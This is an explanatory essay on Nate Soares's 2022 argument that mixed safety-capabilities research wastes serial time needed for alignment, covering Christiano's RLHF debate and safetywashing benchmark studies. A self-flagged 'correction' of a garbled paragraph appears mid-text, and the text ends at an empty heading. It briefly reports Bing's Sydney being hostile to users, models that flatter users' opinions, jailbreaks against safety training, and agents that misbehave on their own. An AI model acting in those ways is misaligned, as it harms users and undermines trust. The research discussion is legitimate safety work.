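# Soares's note on differential technological development and the need for serial time

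## What is differential technological development, and where did the concern about serial research come from?

Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in 2002, and people who worry about advanced AI now use it when deciding which research to do, fund or publish. In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied it to research that makes AI systems both safer and more powerful. In *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022), he argued that most such research does more harm than good because it uses up years needed for the hardest part of the safety problem.

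Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever goals they serve. Soares expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would very likely lead to human extinction if it arrived before alignment research had succeeded. This is why there is interest in timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until someone builds AGI. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median answer was 9 years. The mean was 14.6, partly because one person answered 52.

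Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI's research team in April 2014, according to *Nate Soares*, a speaker profile from the Washington think tank ITIF. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what goals, optimization and agency are. In 2017 it shifted its focus to a more engineering-heavy programme. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed".

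In 2022 MIRI was looking for a better plan, supporting its older research on a small scale, and writing up its views for others in the field. The following year MIRI announced that Soares had handed the senior post to Malo Bourgon and become president. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave public communication and policy as the top priority, in the hope of an international agreement to hold back frontier AI. Many people now know Soares for co-writing the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he discussed on Jon Bateman's podcast in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025).

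### Bostrom's principle

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argued that bans are a weak safeguard against dangerous technologies. Someone will probably build any feasible technology that promises large profits, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But Bostrom thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics early and biological weapons as late as possible.

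Bostrom also counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them, in which case they are an advantage. One might infer from this that work is good if it helps safety more than it adds to danger.

Bostrom later changed the emphasis of his idea. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked people to pay attention to how fast different technologies develop relative to one another. *Differential technological development*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage. By 2019 he was writing about the development of technologies rather than their implementation, and he focused on those that raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later wrote what they believed was the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively.

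It is often hard to tell whether a given technology is protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes cases where well-informed people give opposite answers, each calling theirs obvious. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, since the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help control nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way. Anyone who says that a piece of AI research is good on balance is making the same kind of forecast and can be wrong in the same way.

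"Slower" is also ambiguous. MichaelA (2021), in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, separated three reasons for wanting a technology to come later. The first is order, because safety techniques should exist before the AI systems that need them. If order were the only concern, it wouldn't matter whether the AI arrived in 5 years or 50, as long as the techniques were equally likely to come first. The second is gradualness, because development in many small steps gives people warnings and more time to work with a fairly clear picture of what is coming. The third is distance from now, because a later date leaves more time for whatever protective work is happening anyway, including the development of norms and institutions that nobody has listed as desired inventions.

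The ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress mainly affects which comes first. Two research programmes with the same ratio can still leave very different numbers of years for safety work. This difference matters only if some of that work takes years no matter how many people do it.

### Serial and parallelizable research

A commenter under Soares's note used the familiar example that nine pregnant women do not produce a baby in one month. Nine women can have nine babies far sooner than one woman could, but adding more women does not help produce a single baby by next month.

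Suppose a research project needs 100 person-years, where a person-year is the work one person does in a year. If the work is parallelizable, 100 people might each take a piece and finish in a year. If it is serial, each step needs the result of the step before, so most of the 100 people will have to wait. The project then needs serial time, the calendar years left before some deadline. Most real research lies somewhere between these extremes, so the claim that came to matter is that alignment research depends more heavily on serial time than capabilities research does.

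### Yudkowsky's question about economic growth

Yudkowsky (2013) made that comparison nine years before Soares's note, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* FAI stands for "friendly AI", the term at the time for aligned AI. He made the comparison while asking whether economic growth was good news. He had grown up thinking of growth as a very large part of human welfare, and still thought so as a first approximation, but he worried about a future that comes down to a race between friendly and unfriendly AI.

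Yudkowsky thought friendly AI needs a theory of how a system can improve itself while keeping its goals stable, and may also need a way to get the right goals into it. He expected this work to be mathematical, with each insight building on earlier ones. The builders of an unfriendly AI can "cobble together" many pieces, and they also gain more from brute computing power. Economic growth puts more people and computers into both efforts, but it speeds up work that divides easily much more than work that has to proceed in sequence. Growth therefore brings the deadline closer faster than it advances friendly AI, and Yudkowsky said he would prefer the deadline to fall in 2055 instead of 2035.

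He anticipated the reply that growth means more money for altruists and more geniuses who might work on friendly AI. Growth also brings more money and geniuses to the rest of the AI field, so counting only the first effect doesn't show that growth is good. He added that he was asking whether a well-meaning person should pass up chances to help growth along, not proposing a campaign to slow the world economy, which he said would have very small effects and carry its own risks.

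Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, offered numbers for a related argument. In Dai's example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world puts 10 units a year into the first and 1 unit a year into the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Friendly AI has received only about 100 of its 2,000 units by then in either case, so growth has not reduced the work done on it. But growth has removed 65 years in which something might have changed the ratio between the two efforts. Delay can therefore be valuable even if no research is serial, and Dai's case for it is easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's.

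### The replies of Christiano and Grace

The most sustained criticism came from Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who went on to co-invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In the comments under Yudkowsky's post he broke the argument into five claims:

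1. Whether the world gets friendly or unfriendly AI is the most important influence on future welfare.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant AI work has already begun.
3. Which kind the world gets depends mainly on whether a theory of stable goals is ready.
4. The main difficulty in producing that theory, compared with the work on unfriendly AI, is its serial depth.
5. An extra 1% of economic activity this year noticeably changes how parallel the relevant AI work is.

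Christiano did not see how anyone could defend a probability above one half for any of these five claims, and he put the probability of all five together below 1%. (Five independent claims at exactly one half would come to about 3%.) Even if all five were true, he guessed, a year of 1% higher output would make the future only 0.002% worse. Discounting for the low probability that they were all true left him with 0.00002%, which almost any other effect of growth would outweigh, his main example being a lower risk of war.

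Yudkowsky answered that a list like this can make any event look improbable, including events that have happened. One could list many things that supposedly had to go right for a moon landing, leave out every alternative route, and conclude that nobody ever got there. He also thought Christiano had split one claim into two. In his view, the important claim was that friendly AI contains problems that need insight and are harder to parallelize than the many makeshift designs that might yield unfriendly AI. He gave this odds of 2:1 to 4:1, or a probability of about 67% to 80%, and admitted that it was the weakest part of his case. He gave 5:1 or 10:1 to the claim that everything depends on the kind of AI, and 10:1 or better to the link between growth and AI work. Multiplying the probabilities implied by these odds gives roughly a half to two thirds.

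Another difference was that Christiano cared how large the effect was, while Yudkowsky mostly cared whether it was positive or negative. Christiano did argue that growth should help on the whole, because it speeds up nearly everything people are trying to do more than it speeds up wars, accidents and natural disasters. Pressed for a concrete case, he imagined a better-educated world in which someone correctly decides to delay running an AI. Yudkowsky replied that faster growth would bring the world to that decision sooner, after less serial thought.

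Christiano's objection seems hard to refute when applied to economic growth, because a year's output affects how AI turns out only through a long chain of causes.

*Correction: the last paragraph came out garbled. It should read as follows, and the section continues from it.*

Christiano's objection is strong when applied to economic growth, because the path from one year's output to the fate of AI is so long. It is weaker when applied to AI research, because someone who publishes a better way to train AI systems brings AGI closer directly, and the argument no longer needs a claim about the wider economy. The argument still depends on the claims about a theory of stable goals and how much serial research it requires, which Christiano also doubted. He compared the argument to saying that extra engineers make a dam less safe, because one of them might stumble on an ad hoc way to build it before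 anyone understands dams.

Katja Grace, who also wrote on the forum, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect on parallelization. If output rises and population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several would have shared, and can get further before a newcomer has to start from scratch. On this view, growth resembles slowing down time. Her argument depends on growth making researchers more productive without drawing many more of them into AI, whereas Yudkowsky expected a wealthier planet to have more AI researchers. It also depends on growth speeding up thinking itself. Robotic cars free up hours, but an idea that takes ten years to mature may not mature any faster as a result.

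### The defence of mixed research

Christiano returned to the question of speed in a 2019 interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*). Robert Wiblin asked whether people should be happy if all AI progress, in both safety and capabilities, went 20% faster. Christiano thought it mattered little for alignment and was roughly neutral in the long term. A LessWrong reader later cited this answer as evidence that Christiano rejected the view that safety research parallelizes worse than capabilities research. The answer does cast doubt on Yudkowsky's conclusion, but Christiano did not mention parallelization. Wiblin had also assumed in his question that safety would speed up by the same 20%, which someone who thinks safety research is mostly serial would deny.

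The same conversation contains an early defence of working on capabilities for the sake of safety. Wiblin suggested that a machine learning graduate who could not yet find a safety job might take one that advances AI in general, learn the field, and switch later. Christiano broadly agreed. He said he would accept a world with twice as many people in machine learning if half of them cared about the long term, though the main drawback would be less time to think about alignment.

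By 2022 Soares was hearing a more direct version from researchers about their own projects. Some conceded that their work advanced capabilities, but said that "it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities, so it's good on net". Others held that alignment research could not get far until there was an artificial mind to study, so building one sooner would help. The first defence follows from Bostrom's remark about neutral developments. By this reasoning, a project that yields two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress is good on net, regardless of how it affects when AGI arrives.

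## What does Soares's note argue?

Soares rejected this reasoning and explained why with a toy model. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in chunks of 5 years each, so 180 people could finish them in 5 years. Soares thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would work for 10 years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. They would be employed for a total of 18,000 person-years to produce 900 person-years of useful work.

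The other 100 person-years are serial. They form four chunks, each of which takes at least 25 years no matter how many people work on it. The chunks can be done in parallel, so four people who start today could finish all of them in 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years off, the four people working on the serial chunks will finish their 25 years of work with one year to spare. If AGI comes two years sooner, all four will be a year short of finishing. Soares called the loss of those two years "a death sentence", even if the research that caused it also completed all 900 person-years of parallelizable work. The four people would also miss the original deadline by a year if they started two years from now.

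### The ratio of alignment to capabilities

Soares argues that people who say their work yields two units of alignment for one of capabilities are treating all person-years of alignment research as interchangeable. In his toy model, a project could complete 90% of all alignment research and still turn a success into a failure by shortening the time available by two years. It is hard to imagine a real project contributing that much to alignment.

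The 900 person-years are also worth less than they seem, because 45 people could have done the same work before the deadline. Each would work through four 5-year chunks in turn, finishing in 20 years. The project has therefore used up two years that nobody can replace on work that there was already enough time to do.

Within this model, it would make more sense to compare the years a project cuts from the serial part with the years it cuts from the time until AGI. If a theoretical insight shortens each chunk from 25 years to 22 and brings AGI forward from 26 years to 24, the work finishes two years before AGI instead of one. The insight has to shorten all four chunks, because the work isn't finished until the slowest one is.

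Soares had the impression that people who used the two-for-one argument were mostly giving up serial time to get a bit more parallelizable work done. He felt "relatively confident" that this applied to many people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and FAIR (Meta's AI research lab) who justified their capabilities work by its benefits for alignment. When a reader was dismayed to see Anthropic on the list, Soares said he had picked organizations where people seemed to believe that alignment research must wait until there is an AGI to study. He added that Anthropic seemed to be doing the best of the four at not advancing the publicly known state of the art.

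A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people can argue for almost any estimate of the ratio, because most of the ways a project might help alignment lie in the future. The commenter added that researchers will want to conclude that their own work is good on balance.

Another reader asked what the equivalent model for building AGI would look like. Capabilities research might also have a serial part. If so, work on that part would do the most to bring AGI closer, and a project that helped only with the parallelizable parts of alignment and capabilities research would do little harm. Soares's toy model doesn't cover this case because it takes the two lost years as given. The reader guessed that Soares thinks building AGI needs little or no further serial research. Without some such assumption, it isn't clear that a typical project that advances both fields would make alignment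 lose enough serial time to matter.

### Which research is serial?

Soares's clearest example of parallelizable research is what he calls "AI psychologizing". If people built fairly comprehensible artificial minds and had good tools for looking inside them, a large number of researchers could divide up the work of figuring out what such a mind was thinking and how. Soares doubted that this would happen in practice, but if it did, he could imagine most of the person-years in alignment going into understanding the first artificial mind.

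Soares's clearest example of serial research is work that needs a theoretical understanding of minds or optimization, or "just the right concepts" for thinking about them. He thought people might need a lot of this work before they could reliably point an AGI at a goal or task of their choosing.

As a rule of thumb, Soares considered research more parallelizable the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, since many people can make observations at once. He considered it more serial the more it depends on a good theoretical framework. Much of the alignment research of 2022 fell between these two kinds.

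Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, is hard to place on this scale. One reader argued that parts of it are serial, such as finding the best way to interpret transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The reader added that some of this work requires fairly capable systems. Small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits contain filters that people can't make sense of, but the filters in deeper networks trained on a large collection of photographs are mostly understandable. If this is right, some capabilities progress is a step in the serial research, and the question is how capable a system has to be before studying it is worth the time lost.

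Soares did not deny that alignment research sometimes has to wait for capabilities. In December 2022 a MIRI colleague wrote up his views from notes in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*. According to it, Soares wanted the field to run experiments on machine learning systems as well as do abstract theory. But he thought researchers already had plenty of systems to study, and that their understanding lagged far behind what those systems could do. If he ran the world's machine learning efforts, he would pause capabilities work until people found a plan that would probably succeed. He also thought a single researcher or company could do good by holding back, even if nobody else did.

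### The conscientious capabilities researcher

The note contains an invented dialogue, "based on a true story", between Soares and a capabilities researcher who cares about safety. The researcher says that alignment is harder because there is no artificial mind to examine. The researcher claims to be making alignment research possible by building more capable systems now, while being personally willing to stop at the brink of AGI.

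Soares replies that there will not be much time left at the brink, because several groups tend to make the same discovery around the same time. He expects researchers to share most of the crucial insights publicly before they learn to keep them secret, and he thinks the world is bad at computer security. He also expects excited people to persuade themselves that it is fine to keep going.

The researcher then concedes that few calendar years may be left by that point, but says there will be far more researcher-years. The researcher argues that top scientists will find alignment more interesting once a misaligned mind exists, people will take the danger more seriously when it is close, and there will be more money in solving alignment.

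This is the researcher's strongest point, and Soares grants it for the sake of argument. He thinks humanity still fails even if all those people turn up, because the plan works only if alignment needs little serial research. In the toy model, 10,000 people working for 5 years at the brink would supply 50,000 person-years, 50 times what alignment needs in total. But if nobody had started on the serial chunks before then, each would still need another 20 years. Soares expected "a handful of years if we're lucky" between an early form of AGI and the end of the available time.

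His reason for thinking that some research can't be hurried comes from the history of mathematics and physics. He finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without a researcher going off for several years to rebuild the relevant concepts. (A reader of a later post by Soares had the impression that collaborators had greatly helped both Einstein and Grothendieck. That would not make the work quick, but it makes the picture of a lone thinker less convincing.)

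Soares also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. Students who learn these concepts gain enough technical skill to see the problem, and they are still young enough to find a new way of looking at it. They replace the old concepts, and the process may then repeat. He quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths become accepted because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them.

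If alignment needs three rounds of this, a rush at the end will not be enough, however many people join. Soares said even the 25 years in his toy model felt fast for such a process. Three rounds in 25 years would leave just over 8 years for each, much less than the usual gap between generations of scientists.

### Agent foundations

Soares was more lenient towards agent foundations, even where it might advance capabilities. MIRI had worked on this kind of theory for years, so one might suspect him of favouring his own field, but he was not optimistic about it. He guessed that it would not work, and still thought that it was worth trying and that more people should do it. He gave four reasons for treating it differently:

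1. The progress it makes on alignment seems much more serial than most of what the field produces.
2. If it went so much better than he expected that it boosted capabilities, it would probably bring a lot of alignment progress too. A better understanding of optimization would help with what he calls the capabilities generalization problem, in which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not.
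3. The people who do it are not in the habit of publishing record-breaking machine learning results, so he trusted them more to hold back if they found a way to produce one.
4. Most machine learning researchers are paying attention to other things, so they would be less likely to rush to use a breakthrough if details leaked out.

Only the reasons about serial progress and optimization concern the content of the research. The other two concern the habits of a small community and how little outsiders notice it, and both could change if the research began to succeed.

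On the other hand, Soares noted that unusual research, if it shortens timelines at all, is more likely to shorten them a lot. Somebody else would probably have had the idea behind a mainstream result a few months or years later, so publishing it makes less difference. He therefore wanted both kinds of researchers to be careful about what they published.

Soares did not want people to read the note as an attack on alignment research. He did not say that all alignment research that risks advancing capabilities is bad, or that everyone should move to agent foundations. Most of the good futures he could imagine went well mainly because people made major progress on alignment over the coming years and decades. He admitted in a footnote that "decades" was longer than his median estimate of the time left, but he used the word because he thought humanity probably had more time in any future where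 it succeeded.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

In a 2023 follow-up, Soares gave another reason to think that alignment needs a lot of serial time. He said that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers would let it finish in about a quarter of the time.

In Soares's experience, each new researcher with the vision and drive to lead a project took a new direction. He saw no synergy between the research programmes of Yudkowsky and Christiano, and he thought that adding John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, did not really speed up either programme. He had tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to pursue the same direction together, and had failed. He thought this was because there are a great many directions to explore, few people have an intuition that could lead to a solution, and any two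 of those people are likely to have different intuitions, not because anyone was doing something wrong.

Soares offered what he called a "crappy toy model" of the result. In it, every visionary's approach succeeds after 30 years of study, so the first solution arrives 30 years after the first visionary started, no matter how many others join. He acknowledged that real approaches take different lengths of time, so extra people help at least a little.

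How much it helps to have more people working separately depends on how the time needed for each approach varies. One reader proposed that each approach might have the same chance of succeeding in any given year, with an average wait of 30 years. Ten people working separately would then wait an average of only 3 years for the first success, the same as if they had divided one 30-year project perfectly among themselves. Another reader replied to a similar suggestion that Soares would still be right if every approach needed some minimum time. For example, if each one needed at least 15 years and then another 15 on average, ten people would cut the average wait for the first success from 30 years to 16.5, but no number of people could bring it below 15. So whether researchers work together matters less than whether every approach has a long minimum time.

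Soares also estimated that helpers and operational support might make a visionary about twice as fast. If the 25-year chunks in his 2022 model don't already allow for such help, each would shrink to 12.5 years and finish 13.5 years before an AGI that was 26 years away.

In *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a later LessWrong discussion, Brendan Long suggested ways to get this kind of speed-up. Assistants could cook and mow the lawn for a researcher, and experts could answer questions that would otherwise take a long search. Nathan Helm-Burger proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, assuming that perhaps 1% would succeed. Another participant liked the idea but felt it didn't quite answer the question, since it means running many serial projects at once and hoping that one works.

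Helm-Burger was not surprised that Soares had failed to get researchers to stack. Based on experience in academia, Helm-Burger estimated a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent researchers interested in the same topic would think alike and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 possible pairs, so even at 1 in 200, there is only about a 20% chance that any pair would work. If that estimate is right, researchers may have failed to stack simply because the field is very small.

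### What if nobody knows how long the serial part will take?

The result of Soares's 2022 toy model depends heavily on the numbers he chose. If AGI is 26 years off, losing two years means the serial work won't be finished in time. If AGI is 40 years off, the work will be finished despite the loss, and if it is 20 years off, the work wouldn't have been finished anyway. Nobody knows how long the serial work will take, so it is useful to see how the result changes when that length is uncertain.

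As an illustration with numbers that are not Soares's, suppose the serial part is equally likely to take any length of time from 5 to 45 years. The average is 25 years, as in his model. If AGI is 26 years away, the chance of finishing in time is 21/40, or 52.5%. If a piece of research brings AGI forward to 24 years away, the chance falls to 19/40, or 47.5%.

Suppose the same research also raises the chance that the parallelizable part gets done from 80% to 90%, even allowing for the two lost years. If the two parts are independent, the research increases the chance of finishing both from 42% (52.5% × 80%) to 42.75% (47.5% × 90%), so a researcher who called it "good on net" would be right.

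The answer changes if AGI is closer. With everything else the same:

| AGI arrives without the research | AGI arrives with the research | Chance of success without it | Chance of success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 38 years | 70% | 74.25% |
| 26 years | 24 years | 42% | 42.75% |
| 10 years | 8 years | 10% | 6.75% |

Losing two years matters much more when only 10 are left, because it removes a larger share of the cases in which the serial work would have finished in time. Someone who expects AGI within about a decade, as MIRI's researchers typically did in 2023, therefore has more reason to accept Soares's conclusion than his 26-year example suggests. But they also have to accept that the serial work probably won't be finished in time, whether or not those two years are lost.

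The answer also depends on how likely the parallelizable work was to get done anyway. In the 26-year case, the research has to raise that chance from 80% to about 88.4% to make up for the lost years. If the chance was already above about 90.5%, even raising it to 100% would not be enough. Soares says that parallelizable work "is not the bottleneck", and his conclusion follows if he is right. But if people might well fail to do that work, a project that uses up some serial time can still be worthwhile.

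### Who decides what is serial?

One reader objected that giving priority to serial research assumes an all-knowing allocator who assigns researchers to the right problems. The objector argued that real institutions make mistakes, and that people may need the results of parallelizable research before they can tell which serial problems to work on. When another reader asked why Soares's argument needed such an allocator, the objector conceded that it does not logically require one, but said that without one there is less to gain from favouring work that merely looks serial.

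Suppose the toy model has a dozen theoretical problems that look equally promising, but alignment needs only four of them solved. Four researchers who each pick a different problem at random have 1 chance in 495 of choosing the right four. If the field has twelve suitable researchers, they can cover all the problems, which would take 300 person-years, and most of the difficulty goes away. But the list of possible problems in alignment is much longer than twelve, and the right ones may not be on it yet.

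Experiments on real AI systems might show which problems matter. Many people could run these experiments at once, so the work would count as parallelizable under Soares's rule of thumb. But it would not make sense to start the serial work until the experiments were finished. If AGI is 26 years away and the serial work takes 25 years, the experiments have to be finished within a year.

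## How much does safety research speed up AI, and should it be published?

Soares said that trading serial time for parallelizable work was bad but didn't say how bad, and a reader asked him in the comments under his note to put numbers on the claim. The reader pointed out that almost anything people do has some effect on when AGI arrives, and that other effects often matter more, such as how a project changes the attitudes of the people building AI.

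The harm would be small if safety work didn't speed up the serial part of building AGI. Another reader thought that scaling (training ever larger models) was almost the only kind of capabilities work that shortens timelines, and later added a second kind, work on making AI systems pursue goals. If so, most safety research shortens timelines very little.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

The best-documented case is RLHF. Christiano began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. By the time he left at the start of 2021, colleagues were turning it into something OpenAI could use in its products. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published a defence of this work, arguing that it is hard to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems before solving the basic ones, and that many proposals more ambitious than RLHF need the same technical ingredients.

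In a footnote he added later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

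He thought the effect was small for several reasons. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led to faster progress later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

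Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant, released when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that crediting every important product and decision with effects this large would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

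Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than the $10 billion figure suggested. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI. He was even more worried that more companies would join the race.

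Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF sped up AI by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's estimate of a "few days" is much lower partly because it covers only his own contribution and partly because he thought other people would have done the same work. For example, he thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's work. This example didn't convince Habryka, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell AI. Habryka would have found it more convincing if labs with no connection to Christiano had set up RLHF teams.

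In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for being hostile to users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as a sign that chatbots weren't commercially viable without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so Sydney is only weak evidence about whether chatbots need RLHF to be commercially viable.

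Christiano conceded that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. He had wanted RLHF early so he could move on to more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, but those methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. He also conceded that there was a stronger case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train large language models than by developing RLHF.

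### What does a few days cost?

In the earlier illustration, the serial work is equally likely to take anywhere from 5 to 45 years, so losing a year lowers the chance of finishing it by 2.5 percentage points. Losing three days lowers it by about 0.02 points. The table compares the three-day loss with the longer estimates. The last two columns assume that the parallelizable work has an 80% chance of being finished without the project, and show how high the project would have to raise that chance to make up for the lost time.

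| Time lost | Fall in the chance of finishing the serial work | Break-even chance if AGI is 26 years away | Break-even chance if AGI is 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.02 points | 80.03% | 80.1% |
| 4 weeks | 0.2 points | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| 16 weeks | 0.8 points | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| 2 years | 5 points | 88.4% | impossible |

If Christiano is right that RLHF sped up AI by only a few days, it had to help alignment only slightly to be worthwhile, even if Soares is right that serial time is the scarce resource. If Habryka's estimate of 16 weeks is right and AGI is 10 years away, RLHF had to help a lot.

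Soares was criticizing a large group of people, though, and small speedups add up. If 100 people each brought AGI closer by three days, and the effects simply added, together they would bring it about 10 months closer and lower the chance of finishing the serial work by 2 percentage points. The benefits of their work would add up too. But it is harder to argue for a whole group that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Schulman's team could perhaps have replaced Christiano's, but if all the safety-minded researchers had held back, fewer people would have been left to replace them.

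### Measuring capabilities externalities

Measuring these effects would be better than guessing them years later. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a way to do this. It uses the term "capabilities externalities" for advances in general capabilities that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. One of its examples is training a model on what users prefer, because users prefer smarter models.

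They want researchers who develop a safety method to measure how much it improves a safety metric, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs. They also want them to measure how much it improves measures that correlate with general capability, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores. The researchers can then tell whether they have improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

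Soares would say that a better balance is not enough, because this is the two-for-one argument again. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend a more cautious standard, under which safety research should avoid improving general capabilities at all. They consider the objection that some safety problems can't be studied without more capable AI. They reply that researchers can already work on plenty of neglected safety problems, and can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and then study the results.

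These measurements would miss much of what Habryka was worried about. A test of image recognition or game playing can show that a method makes a model more capable, but not that it will help sell a product, attract billions of dollars or give another researcher an idea.

Measuring the safety side is hard too. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, with Hendrycks as senior author, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks and combined each model's results into a single score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks, all scored so that a higher number means a safer model.

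| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI that is smarter than people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
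| Resisting tricks that people use to get round safety training | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A company could train a larger model, score better on those benchmarks and advertise this as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

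Sometimes the problem comes from how a benchmark calculates its scores. Two common measures test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, which also rewards the model for being right more often, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the other, which measures only the mismatch, had a 20.1% correlation.

A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better, not that research aimed at improving the score makes models more capable. We therefore can't use these results to estimate how much safety research has shortened timelines, but they are more useful for judging its benefits. If larger models will do better on a benchmark anyway, a project that improves the score today may add little to alignment in the long run, and any serial time it uses up is wasted. Ren and colleagues similarly advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems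 that scaling won't fix.

More recent work makes a ratio look even harder to calculate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked models quite differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same property, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The overall results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. The paper notes that the benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, since a property like bias may have several parts that don't correlate with each other. But if there is no common scale for safety, it is unclear what "two units of alignment" would mean.

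The evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, is also mixed. A survey, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), found that their capabilities and safety seem to improve only partly together, and that training aimed specifically at safety made them much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. This is some reason to think that people can do useful safety work without advancing capabilities much. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. It classes 24 of 40 benchmarks as "safety-only", so researchers using one of these would need a separate test to learn whether they had also advanced capabilities.

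### Has interpretability research made AI more capable?

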